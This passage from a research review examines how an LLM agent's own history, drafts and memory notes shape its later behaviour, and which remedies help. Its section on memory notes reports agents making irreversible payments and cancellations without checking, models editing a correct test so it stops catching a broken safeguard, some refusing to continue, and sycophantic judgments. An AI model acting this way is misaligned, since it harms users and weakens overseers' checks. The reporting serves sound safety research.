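Labelling the draft as wrong did not solve the problem. Two Nemotron models did about as well as they did without a draft, or better, when they correctly judged for themselves that the draft was wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse after making the same judgment. Similarly, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that models trained to correct artificial mistakes often caught an error of their own and then repeated it.

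These results are compatible with the stable accuracy of the Qwen3 reasoning models on running totals. Those models could ignore their earlier answers and add up the numbers again, while a model checking a draft has to read it closely. The drafts also came from three selected models for each task, so many of the drafts a model checked were written by other models. Cheng and colleagues' main results therefore show that wrong solutions mislead models, but not that a model's own solutions mislead it more than another model's.

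In a test of one model, GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy gradually declined as the model repeatedly revised its own previous answer. Accuracy rose when the model instead wrote separate solutions and the most common answer was used.

### Are loops a form of copying?

When a model gets stuck repeating the same text, its attention often narrows to a short repeated stretch of its recent output, according to *LoopGuard* (2026). This is what we would expect if the model were copying a pattern, but a map of attention weights can't show whether the narrowing causes the loop or results from it.

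Agents can also repeat actions for practical reasons. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) examined agents that work with data, including cases where a program rewrote their history in a shorter form. In one group of agents, 81% of repeated actions were rechecks of results the agents could still see. In another group, only 14% were, and the agents mostly repeated actions to fetch information that the rewrite had dropped.

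Longer tasks produced more loops. GPT-5.5 looped in 22% of runs on tasks with one to three steps and in 70% of runs on tasks with eleven or more. The amount of computation a task needed also predicted loops fairly well, while an agent's habits in its ordinary runs predicted them no better than chance. A need to keep track of many intermediate values fits these results better than a habit of copying, which would explain them poorly.

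### Persistence in conversations

Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, measured whether a behaviour tends to continue from one answer to the next, and then looked for a matching pattern inside the model. Their method, History-Echoes, covers false answers, refusals and sycophancy (deferring to the user against the facts). They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GPT-OSS-20B on two datasets for each behaviour, with 100 conversations of 20 turns for each model and dataset. Each question resembled the one before it.

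They treated each conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the chance of the next state depends only on the current state. Here there are two states, because an answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't. Suppose a model has these probabilities:

| Current answer | Next answer false | Next answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| False | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Correct | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The trace, which is the sum of the two probabilities of staying in the same state, measures persistence. In this example it is 0.60 + 0.80 = 1.40. Over a long conversation, this model gives false answers a third of the time. If it did so regardless of its previous answer, the trace would be 1/3 + 2/3 = 1.

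The excess over 1 is how much the previous answer changes the probability that the next one is false. That probability is 0.60 after a false answer and 0.20 after a correct one, a difference of 0.40. The difference shrinks to 0.4² = 0.16 after two turns and 0.4³ = 0.064 after three.

The average trace across the six datasets was 1.31. It was highest for the two refusal datasets, at 1.57 and 1.59, which means a refusal was almost 60 percentage points more likely after another refusal than after a non-refusal. The traces for the two false-answer datasets were 1.12 and 1.13. Simhi and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on false answers and sycophancy, and found traces between 0.99 and 1.40.

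A trace above 1 could come from the questions rather than the model's history. Neighbouring questions were similar, so a model that knows little about a subject could get several wrong in a row regardless of its earlier answers. When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the topics, the average trace fell to 1.06. They conclude that history has less influence when a conversation jumps between subjects, but the drop could also mean that much of the original persistence came from the similarity of the questions.

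They partly addressed this by comparing Llama's answers to the same question after different previous answers. Their results give a trace of between 1.03 and 1.20, which means a behaviour was 3 to 20 percentage points more likely after an answer that also showed it. This is better evidence that history matters, but the effect looks much smaller than the main results suggest. The earlier questions could still differ between conversations, so planting the previous answers would be a cleaner test.

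### Internal states and the "geometric trap"

Simhi and colleagues recorded each model's internal state, a long list of numbers, as it began an answer. They took this state from a layer 85% of the way through the model. For each behaviour, they averaged the states for answers that showed it, did the same for answers that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34° to 67° for refusals, 15° to 28° for sycophancy and 6° to 14° for false answers.

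Across the 18 combinations of model and dataset, larger angles tended to occur with higher traces (rank correlation 0.78). Simhi and colleagues call this a geometric trap, in which a wide gap between internal states makes it harder for the model to change its behaviour.

Another measure compared successive internal states. On average, the state rotated by 3% of the angle between the two averages when the behaviour stayed the same and by 77% when it changed. The researchers take the missing 23% as a possible trace of the previous behaviour. However, the amount of rotation doesn't match the amount of persistence well. The states completed 94% of the rotation on one refusal dataset, where persistence was strong, but only about half on TriviaQA, where it was weak.

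The correlation of 0.78 doesn't show that the angle causes persistence. Refusals score high on both measures and false answers score low on both, so the correlation may mostly reflect differences between kinds of behaviour. A model may have a clear internal distinction between refusing and helping, and it may also refuse several similar requests in a row because each one breaks the same rule. Together, these would produce a large angle and a high trace without either causing the other.

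Shuffling the conversations left the angles almost the same (for Llama on one refusal dataset, 67° became 69°), but most of the persistence disappeared. A large angle is therefore not enough to keep a behaviour going, which is further evidence against a simple trap. Simhi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown causation. To test whether a large angle contributes, researchers could shift the model's internal state towards the "no refusal" average after a refusal and see whether another refusal becomes less likely.

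### Tracing anchoring through a model

Researchers studying anchoring have changed models' internal signals directly. In activation patching, they run a model on two versions of a prompt, copy an internal signal from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes.

Huang and colleagues used this method on Llama 3.1 8B with ten questions that had produced anchoring. In the two-step questions, where the model answers a "higher or lower" question before giving an estimate, signals from the anchor number and from the words "higher" and "lower" affected the estimate, but only before the middle layers. Signals from the model's own first answer had almost no effect. The anchor number therefore seems to have mattered more than the model's commitment to an answer, though ten questions and one small model are weak evidence.

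*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* covers 100 questions and four models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt began with an irrelevant sentence about a slot machine that contained either an anchor or a row of Xs. The model then chose from nine answers, including the correct one and both anchors. The researchers measured

m = score of the correct answer − score of the anchor answer

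where the scores are the model's raw outputs before it converts them into probabilities. A high anchor lowered m by an average of 7.10 in the instruction-tuned Qwen model but by only 0.31 in the base Llama model.

The researchers then ranked the connections between the model's components by their estimated effect on m. They kept the signals in the top-ranked connections as they were without the anchor and replaced all the others with signals from the anchored run. If the selected connections carry the anchor's effect, keeping them clean should bring m back to its normal value. The share of the change they restore is

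(m with the connections kept − m with anchor) / (m without anchor − m with anchor)

Suppose m is 2.0 without the anchor and −1.0 with it, a drop of 3.0. If keeping the selected connections clean raises m to 1.7, it reverses 2.7 of that drop, or 90%.

Averaged over selections of different sizes, the best method for ranking connections scored between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect. Methods that ranked whole components, such as attention heads, scored between 0.36 and 0.71. Anchoring in these models therefore seems to depend more on paths between components than on a few biased components. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports results consistent with this in two Qwen models that judged the slant of surfaces in images. Anchoring persisted no matter which single attention head was removed, out of 576 in one model and 784 in the other.

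High and low anchors shared about two thirds of their top connections. Further training changed which connections mattered most. In the base Qwen model, its own top 5% of connections restored 92% of the effect of a low anchor, but the top 5% from the instruction-tuned version restored only 29%. These connections were in earlier layers in Llama, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' result, and in the middle to late layers in Qwen. A developer who found a way to block anchoring in one model would have to check that it still worked after retraining.

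These experiments explain how an irrelevant number can affect an answer, but they don't show whether an agent's own rating from ten turns earlier affects its answers through the same mechanism.

### Knowing the better action and not taking it

Researchers can sometimes read information from a model's internal states that the model doesn't use. For example, *COMPASS* (2026) reports that adjusting the attention heads that best revealed whether an answer was correct did little to improve answers and sometimes made them worse.

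In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) reported a similar gap in agents. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-OSS-20B in a five-by-five grid and on WebShop. In the grid, the agent saw only the neighbouring cells, remembered the ones it had already seen, and had 24 steps to reach a goal. The agents often moved back and forth between the same positions, and Qwen2.5 7B did this in 81% of its runs.

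The researchers trained a probe, a simple linear formula, to estimate the value of each possible action from the model's internal state. In the grid, the value was higher when a move left a shorter route to the goal on the map seen so far. On WebShop, the value was the average final reward over 40 continuations after a click on a product.

The probe often identified the better action when the agent chose a worse one. On WebShop, this happened in 40% to 44% of the decisions tested, while the agent was right and the probe wrong in 8% to 13%. It was also common in the grid (see the table), where the reverse never exceeded 2%.

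Luo and colleagues then tried to make the agents use this information. Pushing the internal state in the direction the probe used had little reliable effect. They had more success when they learned how internal states normally differ between better and worse actions and added that difference while the agent was deciding. The table shows the grid results, with success and loops measured on 100 new maps.

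| Model | Probe right, agent wrong | Reached the goal | Runs with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58.3% | 14% → 30% | 85% → 64% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 58% → 64% | 43% → 38% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 34.2% | 59% → 68% | 41% → 32% |

On WebShop, the average reward rose from 0.36 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5 32B and by 0.03 to 0.04 for the other two models. The smaller gains in the grid are only six to nine maps and could partly be due to chance.

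The edits are good evidence that these internal differences can influence choices. It is less certain that the agents had already worked out the best action. The researchers trained the grid probe on 1,200 maps labeled with the correct values, so the probe may have learned to calculate those values from the agent's internal record of the map. In that case, some of the improvement would come from the probe's training rather than from knowledge the agent had failed to use.

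If the gap is real, it could also affect an interviewing agent. The agent might repeat a question about databases even if its internal state contains enough information to identify the question as a repeat. In De Lima and Yang's interviews, a program always picked the candidate question with the highest score, so this gap could arise only between the internal information and the score.

### Causes of errors and the value of information

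Researchers have causal evidence only for the explanations where they changed the suspected cause themselves. They planted wrong answers and drafts, patched the signals that carry an anchor, and edited the internal states that affect an agent's choice of action. So far, the evidence for the geometric trap and the narrow attention in loops is only correlational.

Most of the causal results concern errors and estimates, not the value of information. A running total has one right answer, so researchers can use it to study how mistakes spread but not whether an agent overvalues a fact it already has. Luo and colleagues' grid values also exclude any benefit from discovering what is in an unseen cell. Their WebShop values come closer to measuring the value of information, because a click can reveal product details that lead to a better purchase. But the final reward also depends on everything else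 that happens after the click, so it doesn't isolate the value of those details, and the experiment did not cover the agents' choice of searches.

De Lima and Yang's interviews could test this more directly. Researchers could give a model two histories with the same facts, only one of which shows the model often choosing repeated questions. If the next repeated question scored higher with that history, the habit of continuing a pattern would be affecting how the model values information.

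## What happens when the history is trimmed, summarised or trained against?

If a model tends to continue whatever its history contains, a developer can shorten the history, rewrite it or train the model to depend on it less. All three have helped small models, and having a program repeatedly cut the history back to a single turn usually worked better than keeping all of it. But an agent that loses its history also loses facts, and notes meant to preserve them can affect later behaviour more than the original conversation does. Most of these studies measured whether agents succeeded at a task, not whether they chose better information.

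### Imitating earlier responses

Conversational inertia is an agent's tendency to imitate its own earlier responses instead of adapting to new results. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found a pattern in models' attention that fits this behaviour. When a model writes a token, it gives extra weight to tokens near the same position in its earlier responses, which produces diagonal lines on a chart of attention weights. As the history grew, attention to the model's earlier responses rose steadily, while attention to incoming results stayed about level.

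The models also repeated their own actions. Qwen3 8B chose the same action as on the previous turn 22% of the time in a maze and 28% of the time in a crafting game. Llama 3.1 8B, which had less diagonal attention, did so 17% of the time in the maze and 6% in the crafting game.

The diagonal lines may have a harmless cause. Agents usually write every response in the same format, so the tenth token of one response often has the same function as the tenth token of another. Wan and colleagues acknowledge they haven't shown that diagonal attention causes failures. Their experiments with the history itself are better evidence.

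### Clipping from twelve turns to one

Wan and colleagues compared four ways of handling the history on eight text-based tasks, including the maze, online shopping, household chores in ALFWorld and puzzles such as 2048.

- **Full history:** the agent sees all its earlier turns, up to a limit of 20 to 60 on most tasks.
- **Sliding window:** the agent sees only the last six turns.
- **Clipping:** the history grows until it reaches twelve turns, and a program then deletes all but the latest one.
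- **Summary:** the program clips the history in the same way, but a model first writes a summary that stays in the prompt.

With clipping, the agent sees turns 1 to 11 when it makes its twelfth decision. After turn 12, the program deletes those eleven turns, so the agent makes its thirteenth decision with only turn 12, the instructions and the latest result. The history then grows until the twenty-third decision, when the agent sees turns 12 to 22, and the program clips again after turn 23. The agent therefore sees between one and eleven turns, or six on average. The sliding window also contains six turns, so the average amount of history can't explain a difference between the two methods.

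The table shows the average scores across the eight tasks, out of 100.

| History | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 54.4 | 48.3 | 64.6 |
| Last six turns | 64.9 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
| Clipped from twelve to one | 68.9 | 59.2 | 71.1 |
| Clipped, with summaries | 68.8 | 57.9 | 67.5 |

Full history had the lowest average for all three models, but it wasn't worst on every task. GPT-4o mini scored higher with full history than with clipping on both ALFWorld (62.0 compared with 54.5) and the shopping site (45.5 compared with 39.8). An agent looking for an object in a house needs to remember which cupboards it has opened, and clipping can delete that information. The effect of clipping also depends on the model, since Qwen3 8B scored higher on ALFWorld with clipping (67.7) than with full history (61.0).

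A test in the maze suggests why clipping can work better than a sliding window. The researchers started agents from the same position with one of two four-step histories, either a direct route or moves right, left, right and left. After the back-and-forth history, agents with a sliding window scored 3.1 and agents with clipping scored 32.8.

The window dropped the four planted steps early in each 60-step run, but the damage lasted. By then, the agent had probably added similar moves of its own, and each new turn gave it another example to copy. Clipping leaves only one example, which makes it easier for the agent to stop repeating the pattern. When the program kept six turns at each clip instead of one, Qwen3 8B's average over the eight tasks fell from 68.9 to 62.1.

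An agent can still get stuck between clips. In one ALFWorld task, an agent took an unexpected result to mean the task was impossible and repeatedly tried to exit until the next clip removed the history.

### Summaries and early answers

Summarising the history is meant to preserve the facts without the agent's habits. On the eight tasks, summaries gave no clear advantage over clipping alone, so Wan and colleagues attribute most of the benefit of summarising to the shorter history. They also tested both methods on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web research questions, using the agent Tongyi DeepResearch. The agent attempted 128 questions twice with each method, and every method continued from the same first twelve steps.

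| What the agent kept at each clip | Correct overall | Answered before the step limit | Correct among early answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier turns | 25.0% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Summaries only | 27.7% | 63.7% | 37.4% |
| Last six turns | 29.3% | 30.9% | 61.0% |
| Summaries and last six turns | 28.1% | 30.8% | 63.3% |

The overall scores are too close to rank the methods with confidence, but keeping only summaries clearly affected when the agent stopped searching. With only summaries, it ended about 40% of its runs early with a wrong answer, compared with 13% when it kept nothing. Its early answers may have been less accurate partly because it answered harder questions early. Even so, by stopping early it gave up the chance to find more evidence on many questions it had got wrong.

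The researchers reviewed the summaries from 15 failed runs. Ten presented uncertain claims as definite, and seven left out searches that had failed, which the agent might then repeat. One summary recorded that the websites contained nothing verifiable, but still listed an author as connected with Bath because "Bath UK author" kept appearing in the search queries. The agent had written those queries itself, so the summary used the agent's own repeated guess as evidence.

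### Training on long and short histories

Wan and colleagues also trained models to resist inertia, using a method they call context preference learning. At each step, the model proposes one action based on its full history and another based only on recent turns. If the two differ, they become a training pair, with the short-history action marked as better. The agent then carries out the long-history action, so the training data includes the poor situations that inertia creates.

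The training minimises

loss = −log σ(0.01 × [log(p(short) / p₀(short)) − log(p(long) / p₀(long))])

where "short" and "long" are the two actions, p is the probability from the model in training, p₀ is the probability from the original model, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both probabilities are for a prompt with the short history. Suppose training raises the short-history action's probability from 0.30 to 0.45 and lowers the other's from 0.40 to 0.20. The part in square brackets rises from 0 to log 3, and the loss falls.

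The researchers collected 1,000 training pairs per task and adjusted only 0.4% of each model's parameters. Training raised Qwen3 8B's average from 68.9 to 72.5 with clipping and from 54.4 to 59.0 with full history. The trained model with full history still scored well below the untrained model with clipping. Llama 3.1 8B barely changed, going from 59.2 to 59.8 with clipping and from 48.3 to 47.9 with full history. The training pairs came from the same eight tasks as the tests, so the results don't show whether training would help on other kinds of task.

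This method needs no correct answers, which makes it easier to apply but also risky, because it treats the short-history action as better even when the long history contains a fact the agent needs. Preferring six turns over a long history gave better results (72.5) than preferring one turn over six (70.3), so very short histories are not always the best guide.

### Sticking to good and bad reasoning

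A model can also keep following a line of reasoning after a user has corrected it. In *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (March 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied conversations in which a user either revealed a problem piece by piece or began with wrong details and corrected them one at a time. GPT-4o rated how closely each final response followed the reasoning in the response before it. The similarity was usually high, and about the same whether the final answer was right or wrong. The researchers call this persistence "contextual inertia".

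In one example, the user wanted the total cost of John's physical therapy, which consisted of 12 two-hour sessions at $125 an hour. In an earlier response, the model had invented an insurance policy that covered 80% of the bill. When the user supplied the hourly price, the model calculated the correct total of $3,000, but then applied the invented insurance and answered $600.

High similarity isn't always a fault, because correcting one number may leave every other step valid. The comparison could also make persistence look more common after bad histories than it was, because the researchers sorted histories by whether the final answer was right. A history in which the model abandoned bad reasoning and recovered therefore counted as good.

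The researchers also used GPT-4o to trace the causes of wrong final answers on problems that the models usually solved when they received all the information at once. It attributed between 70% and 90% of the errors to earlier responses. For OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 mini, the figure was above 70%. These models could often still find the right answer. With eight attempts, success rates in the piece-by-piece conversations were less than 7% below those for single prompts, compared with more than 20% below with one attempt.

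Chen and colleagues used this ability as a training signal. They put all the user's information into a single prompt and checked how probable the untrained model would find the trained model's final response after that prompt. The reward for each response was

reward = correctness + R / 8

where correctness is 1 or 0, and R is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the response's tokens. For a three-token response with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, R is the cube root of 0.432, or about 0.76. The reward is then 1.09 if the answer is correct and 0.09 if it is wrong. Correctness always counts for more, but R favours reasoning the model would have used without the misleading conversation.

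With this training, Qwen3 4B's average accuracy on three tests rose from 65.2% to 78.4%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reached 73.1%, so more than half of the gain didn't depend on the new signal. The training used mathematics, but the model also improved on piece-by-piece coding problems, from 37.0% to 55.2%. After training, models still followed their earlier reasoning closely when the history was good, and less closely when it was bad.

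The method works only if a model can solve the problem once it has all the facts, and in these tests the user volunteers every fact. An interviewing agent has to decide which facts to ask for, so it has no complete prompt to compare against when it chooses a question.

### Removing the model's replies

Another option is to keep the user's messages and delete the model's replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real conversations with GPT-5.2 and three smaller models, using GPT-5 to judge the new responses. Deleting all the earlier replies lowered quality modestly. When each reply was instead replaced with a one-sentence summary, the new responses were often as good as or better than those produced with the full history.

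Part of the reason is that 36.4% of the later user messages made sense on their own. Old replies could also introduce errors. In one conversation, a user asked for code that grouped data with one method and later asked for a different method. With the old reply in its context, the model carried over a setting that didn't suit the new method, which caused a bug.

Agents that use tools are different because their own turns may hold the only record of their actions and results. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports that deleting those turns reduced success to 0% for every model on a set of simulated telephone-company support tasks. The study's method uses a separate model to work out the task from the user's messages, check the earlier replies against it and then rebuild the conversation. This raised accuracy from 15.8% to 64.4% on coding problems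 that a user revealed in pieces, but on the support tasks no version of it did better than keeping the full history.

The model's earlier replies could also mislead the analyser, which was meant to fix that problem. When the analyser could see those replies while working out the task, accuracy on two of three sets of problems was lower than with no intervention. Instructing it to rely only on what the user had asked for did not make up the difference, so the researchers hid the replies at that step. This is a reason to be cautious about summaries, since a model that summarises a misguided conversation may repeat the misunderstanding.

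Some programs shorten old tool results but keep all of the agent's reasoning and actions, as the masking method in *The Complexity Trap* (2025) does. This saves space, but the history still contains the text an agent is most likely to imitate.

### Keeping findings separate from the record

*SCOUT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that keeps its raw record but doesn't use it to write the final answer. The agent answers questions about documents that can run to a million tokens or more. It searches for words, scans sections and reads passages, and the raw record includes all of these steps. When the agent finds something relevant, it adds a short statement to a separate state of knowledge, with a pointer to the supporting passage.

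The agent can also check for gaps by giving the same language model only the question and the state of knowledge and asking it to list what is missing. The agent then chooses its next step using both the state and the raw record, which helps it avoid reading the same passage twice. Once no gaps remain, it writes its answer from the state alone.

The interviewing agent's state might contain "five years of database work (applicant, answer 3)" but not the agent's rating of that answer or the questions that produced no useful information. The pointer to answer 3 records where the claim came from, which Bara's proof showed an agent needs to know to tell a copy from an independent report. The agent may still ignore this information, and two passages can still repeat one underlying source.

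When Zhang and colleagues removed the separate state, which held distilled notes, accuracy fell from 78.2% to 70.5% on LooGLE-v2, a set of questions that require combining distant parts of long documents. The agent then had to use its raw record both to choose steps and to answer, so we can't attribute the whole 7.7-point drop to answering without the notes. Removing only the pointers lowered accuracy to 75.5%.

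In SCOUT, the agent sees the raw record when it chooses its next step, so its old choices can still influence new ones. The researchers measured accuracy and cost, but not whether the separate state reduced repetitive reading.

### Notes that spread too far

Agents increasingly write notes to themselves for later sessions. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether notes from harmless interactions cause harm in unrelated tasks, using five Claude models and GPT-5.6. Each model began a new session with no memory, with a raw transcript of an earlier interaction, or with its own note about that interaction.

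In one experiment, a user asked an agent to do a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user said there was no need to check. In a later session, the agent faced a simulated high-stakes task where it should have asked the user before acting. The table shows how often it acted without asking in 100 everyday scenarios.

| Model | No memory | Raw transcript | Own note |
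|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | <1% | 34% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 23% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 17% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

Notes usually had a larger effect than transcripts, although the two had about equal effects on Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 also took more unsafe actions with notes. In one case, Sonnet 4.6 sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account in all ten trials with a note about deleting test results, and in none of the ten trials without it.

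Another set of scenarios comes close to a direct test of information seeking. No user was available, but the agent could run an optional check before an irreversible action. In one, a user had asked Sonnet 4.6 to cancel a duplicate appointment. Without memory, it compared the two bookings in all ten runs and found that they belonged to different people. With a note from an earlier chore, it cancelled the appointment every time without comparing them. The user in that chore had objected only to being asked for confirmation, but the note also stopped the model from running checks that would not have bothered anyone.

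In terms of the value-of-information rule, the user had given the agent evidence about the burden of asking a question, but none about how useful an answer might be before a large payment. The agents behaved as if a question that wasn't worth asking about a to-do file should never be asked.

Notes also shifted judgments. After users complained that uncritical feedback had hurt them, the models wrote notes about being rigorous. With these notes, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. Notes written after users had asked for kindness made judgments more lenient. With those, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem in 55% of pairs, up from 21%.

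In a third experiment, agents spent ten sessions correctly updating out-of-date software tests. They then saw a correct test that had caught a broken safeguard, such as a faulty permission check. Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault in 3% of runs without memory, 1% with transcripts and 82% with its own notes. For Sonnet 5, storing the procedure as a note was therefore far more harmful than keeping the transcripts. Fable 5 changed the test in this way in only 5% of runs with notes, but it refused to continue in 39% of those runs.

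Liang and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen, and they found both. An agent may write a note that is too broad, or it may later apply a note or transcript too broadly. A judge rated 93% of 599 permission notes as broader than what the user had said. But notes that looked fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest notes, so checking the wording of notes is not enough. The researchers suggest storing each permission with the task it applied to, and asking the user before using a remembered preference to justify an irreversible action, but they tested neither remedy.

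The scenarios were designed to provoke these failures, so the rates are not estimates of how often deployed agents fail. The comparisons between conditions are still strong evidence that an agent's own notes can change what it checks.

### The same events stored in three ways

A note can differ from a transcript in many ways, including which events it leaves out. *When Interpretations Persist* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) kept the events fixed and changed only how a model stored them. The assistant, built on Qwen3.5 9B, received first-person video with data on where the person was looking. It answered questions about earlier moments and later used three of those moments to help answer a new question.

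The researchers stored each moment as a bare answer, a fluent interpretation or an "evidence-bounded" note. If someone looked at a knife and a tomato, the interpretation might be that they were preparing to cut the tomato. The evidence-bounded note would list the knife and tomato as observed and the cutting as inferred, and add what was uncertain and when the statement applied.

The table shows how often the stored history changed a later answer, compared with having no history. The first row covers 648 cases in which all three earlier answers were wrong, and the second covers 714 in which all three were right.

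| Effect on the later answer | Bare answer | Fluent interpretation | Evidence-bounded note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong history made a correct answer wrong | 7.3% | 13.7% | 6.0% |
| Correct history made a wrong answer correct | 41.5% | 50.6% | 47.9% |

Fluent interpretations made the history more influential, which helped in some cases and hurt in others. Evidence-bounded notes kept most of the benefit and removed the extra harm. A second model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, showed much the same pattern. Most real histories in the dataset (61%) contained both right and wrong answers and so fell between these two groups. Across all cases, average accuracy on six tasks was 52.0% without history, 57.1% with interpretations and 58.2% with evidence-bounded notes. But on questions about recalling a scene, accuracy was lower even with evidence-bounded notes (50.9%) than without history (53.6%).

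Correcting a bad entry worked better than deleting it. Ding and colleagues took 117 cases in which an interpretation had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and changed one of the three stored entries in each. Correcting the entry restored the right answer in 41.0% of cases, deleting it in 25.6%, and replacing it with neutral text in 11.1%. The corrections sometimes used the known right answer, which an agent in real use wouldn't have. The other two entries were unchanged and may also have misled the model, which could be why most cases did not recover.

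### What each remedy removes and loses

| Remedy | What it removes or changes | What the agent may lose | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | All but the latest turn, at intervals | Early facts and failed attempts | Task success |
| Summaries | Raw turns, replaced by a model's account | Uncertainty and failed searches | Task success and when agents stopped |
| Context preference learning | The model's preference for actions it would choose with a long history | Willingness to use older facts | Task success and attention |
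| Single-turn training signal | Persistence with bad reasoning | Little on the tests used | Accuracy and similarity to earlier reasoning |
| Deleting the model's replies | Past mistakes and habits | Drafts and tool results | Response quality and task success |
| SCOUT's separate state | The raw record, at the answer step only | Anything the agent never wrote down | Answer accuracy and cost |
| Evidence-bounded notes | The blending of observation with inference | Some of the help from correct history | Accuracy of later answers and alerts |

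None of these studies scored the same candidate with and without the remedy, as De Lima and Yang did with and without the history. In the tasks that involve choosing what to look at, a better score may come from better choices or from better reasoning about the same information. Three findings are more direct evidence: one sentence made some interviewing models discount repeats, the experiment-choosing agents explored slightly more without their raw history, and the controller detected when searches had stalled. Adding reminders can backfire, as Serval's list of codes did.

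The right remedy also depends on the task. In a maze, the current position contains most of the information the agent needs, so it can forget how it got there. An interview has no equivalent of that position, so if a program cut the interviewing agent's history from twelve turns to one, the agent could forget that the applicant had worked with databases and ask again. A better starting point would be to delete the agent's old ratings and reasoning but keep the applicant's answers, with their sources and any uncertainty. The agent would also need a list of questions that had produced nothing useful. Seven of the 15 summaries that Wan and colleagues reviewed lacked this kind of information.
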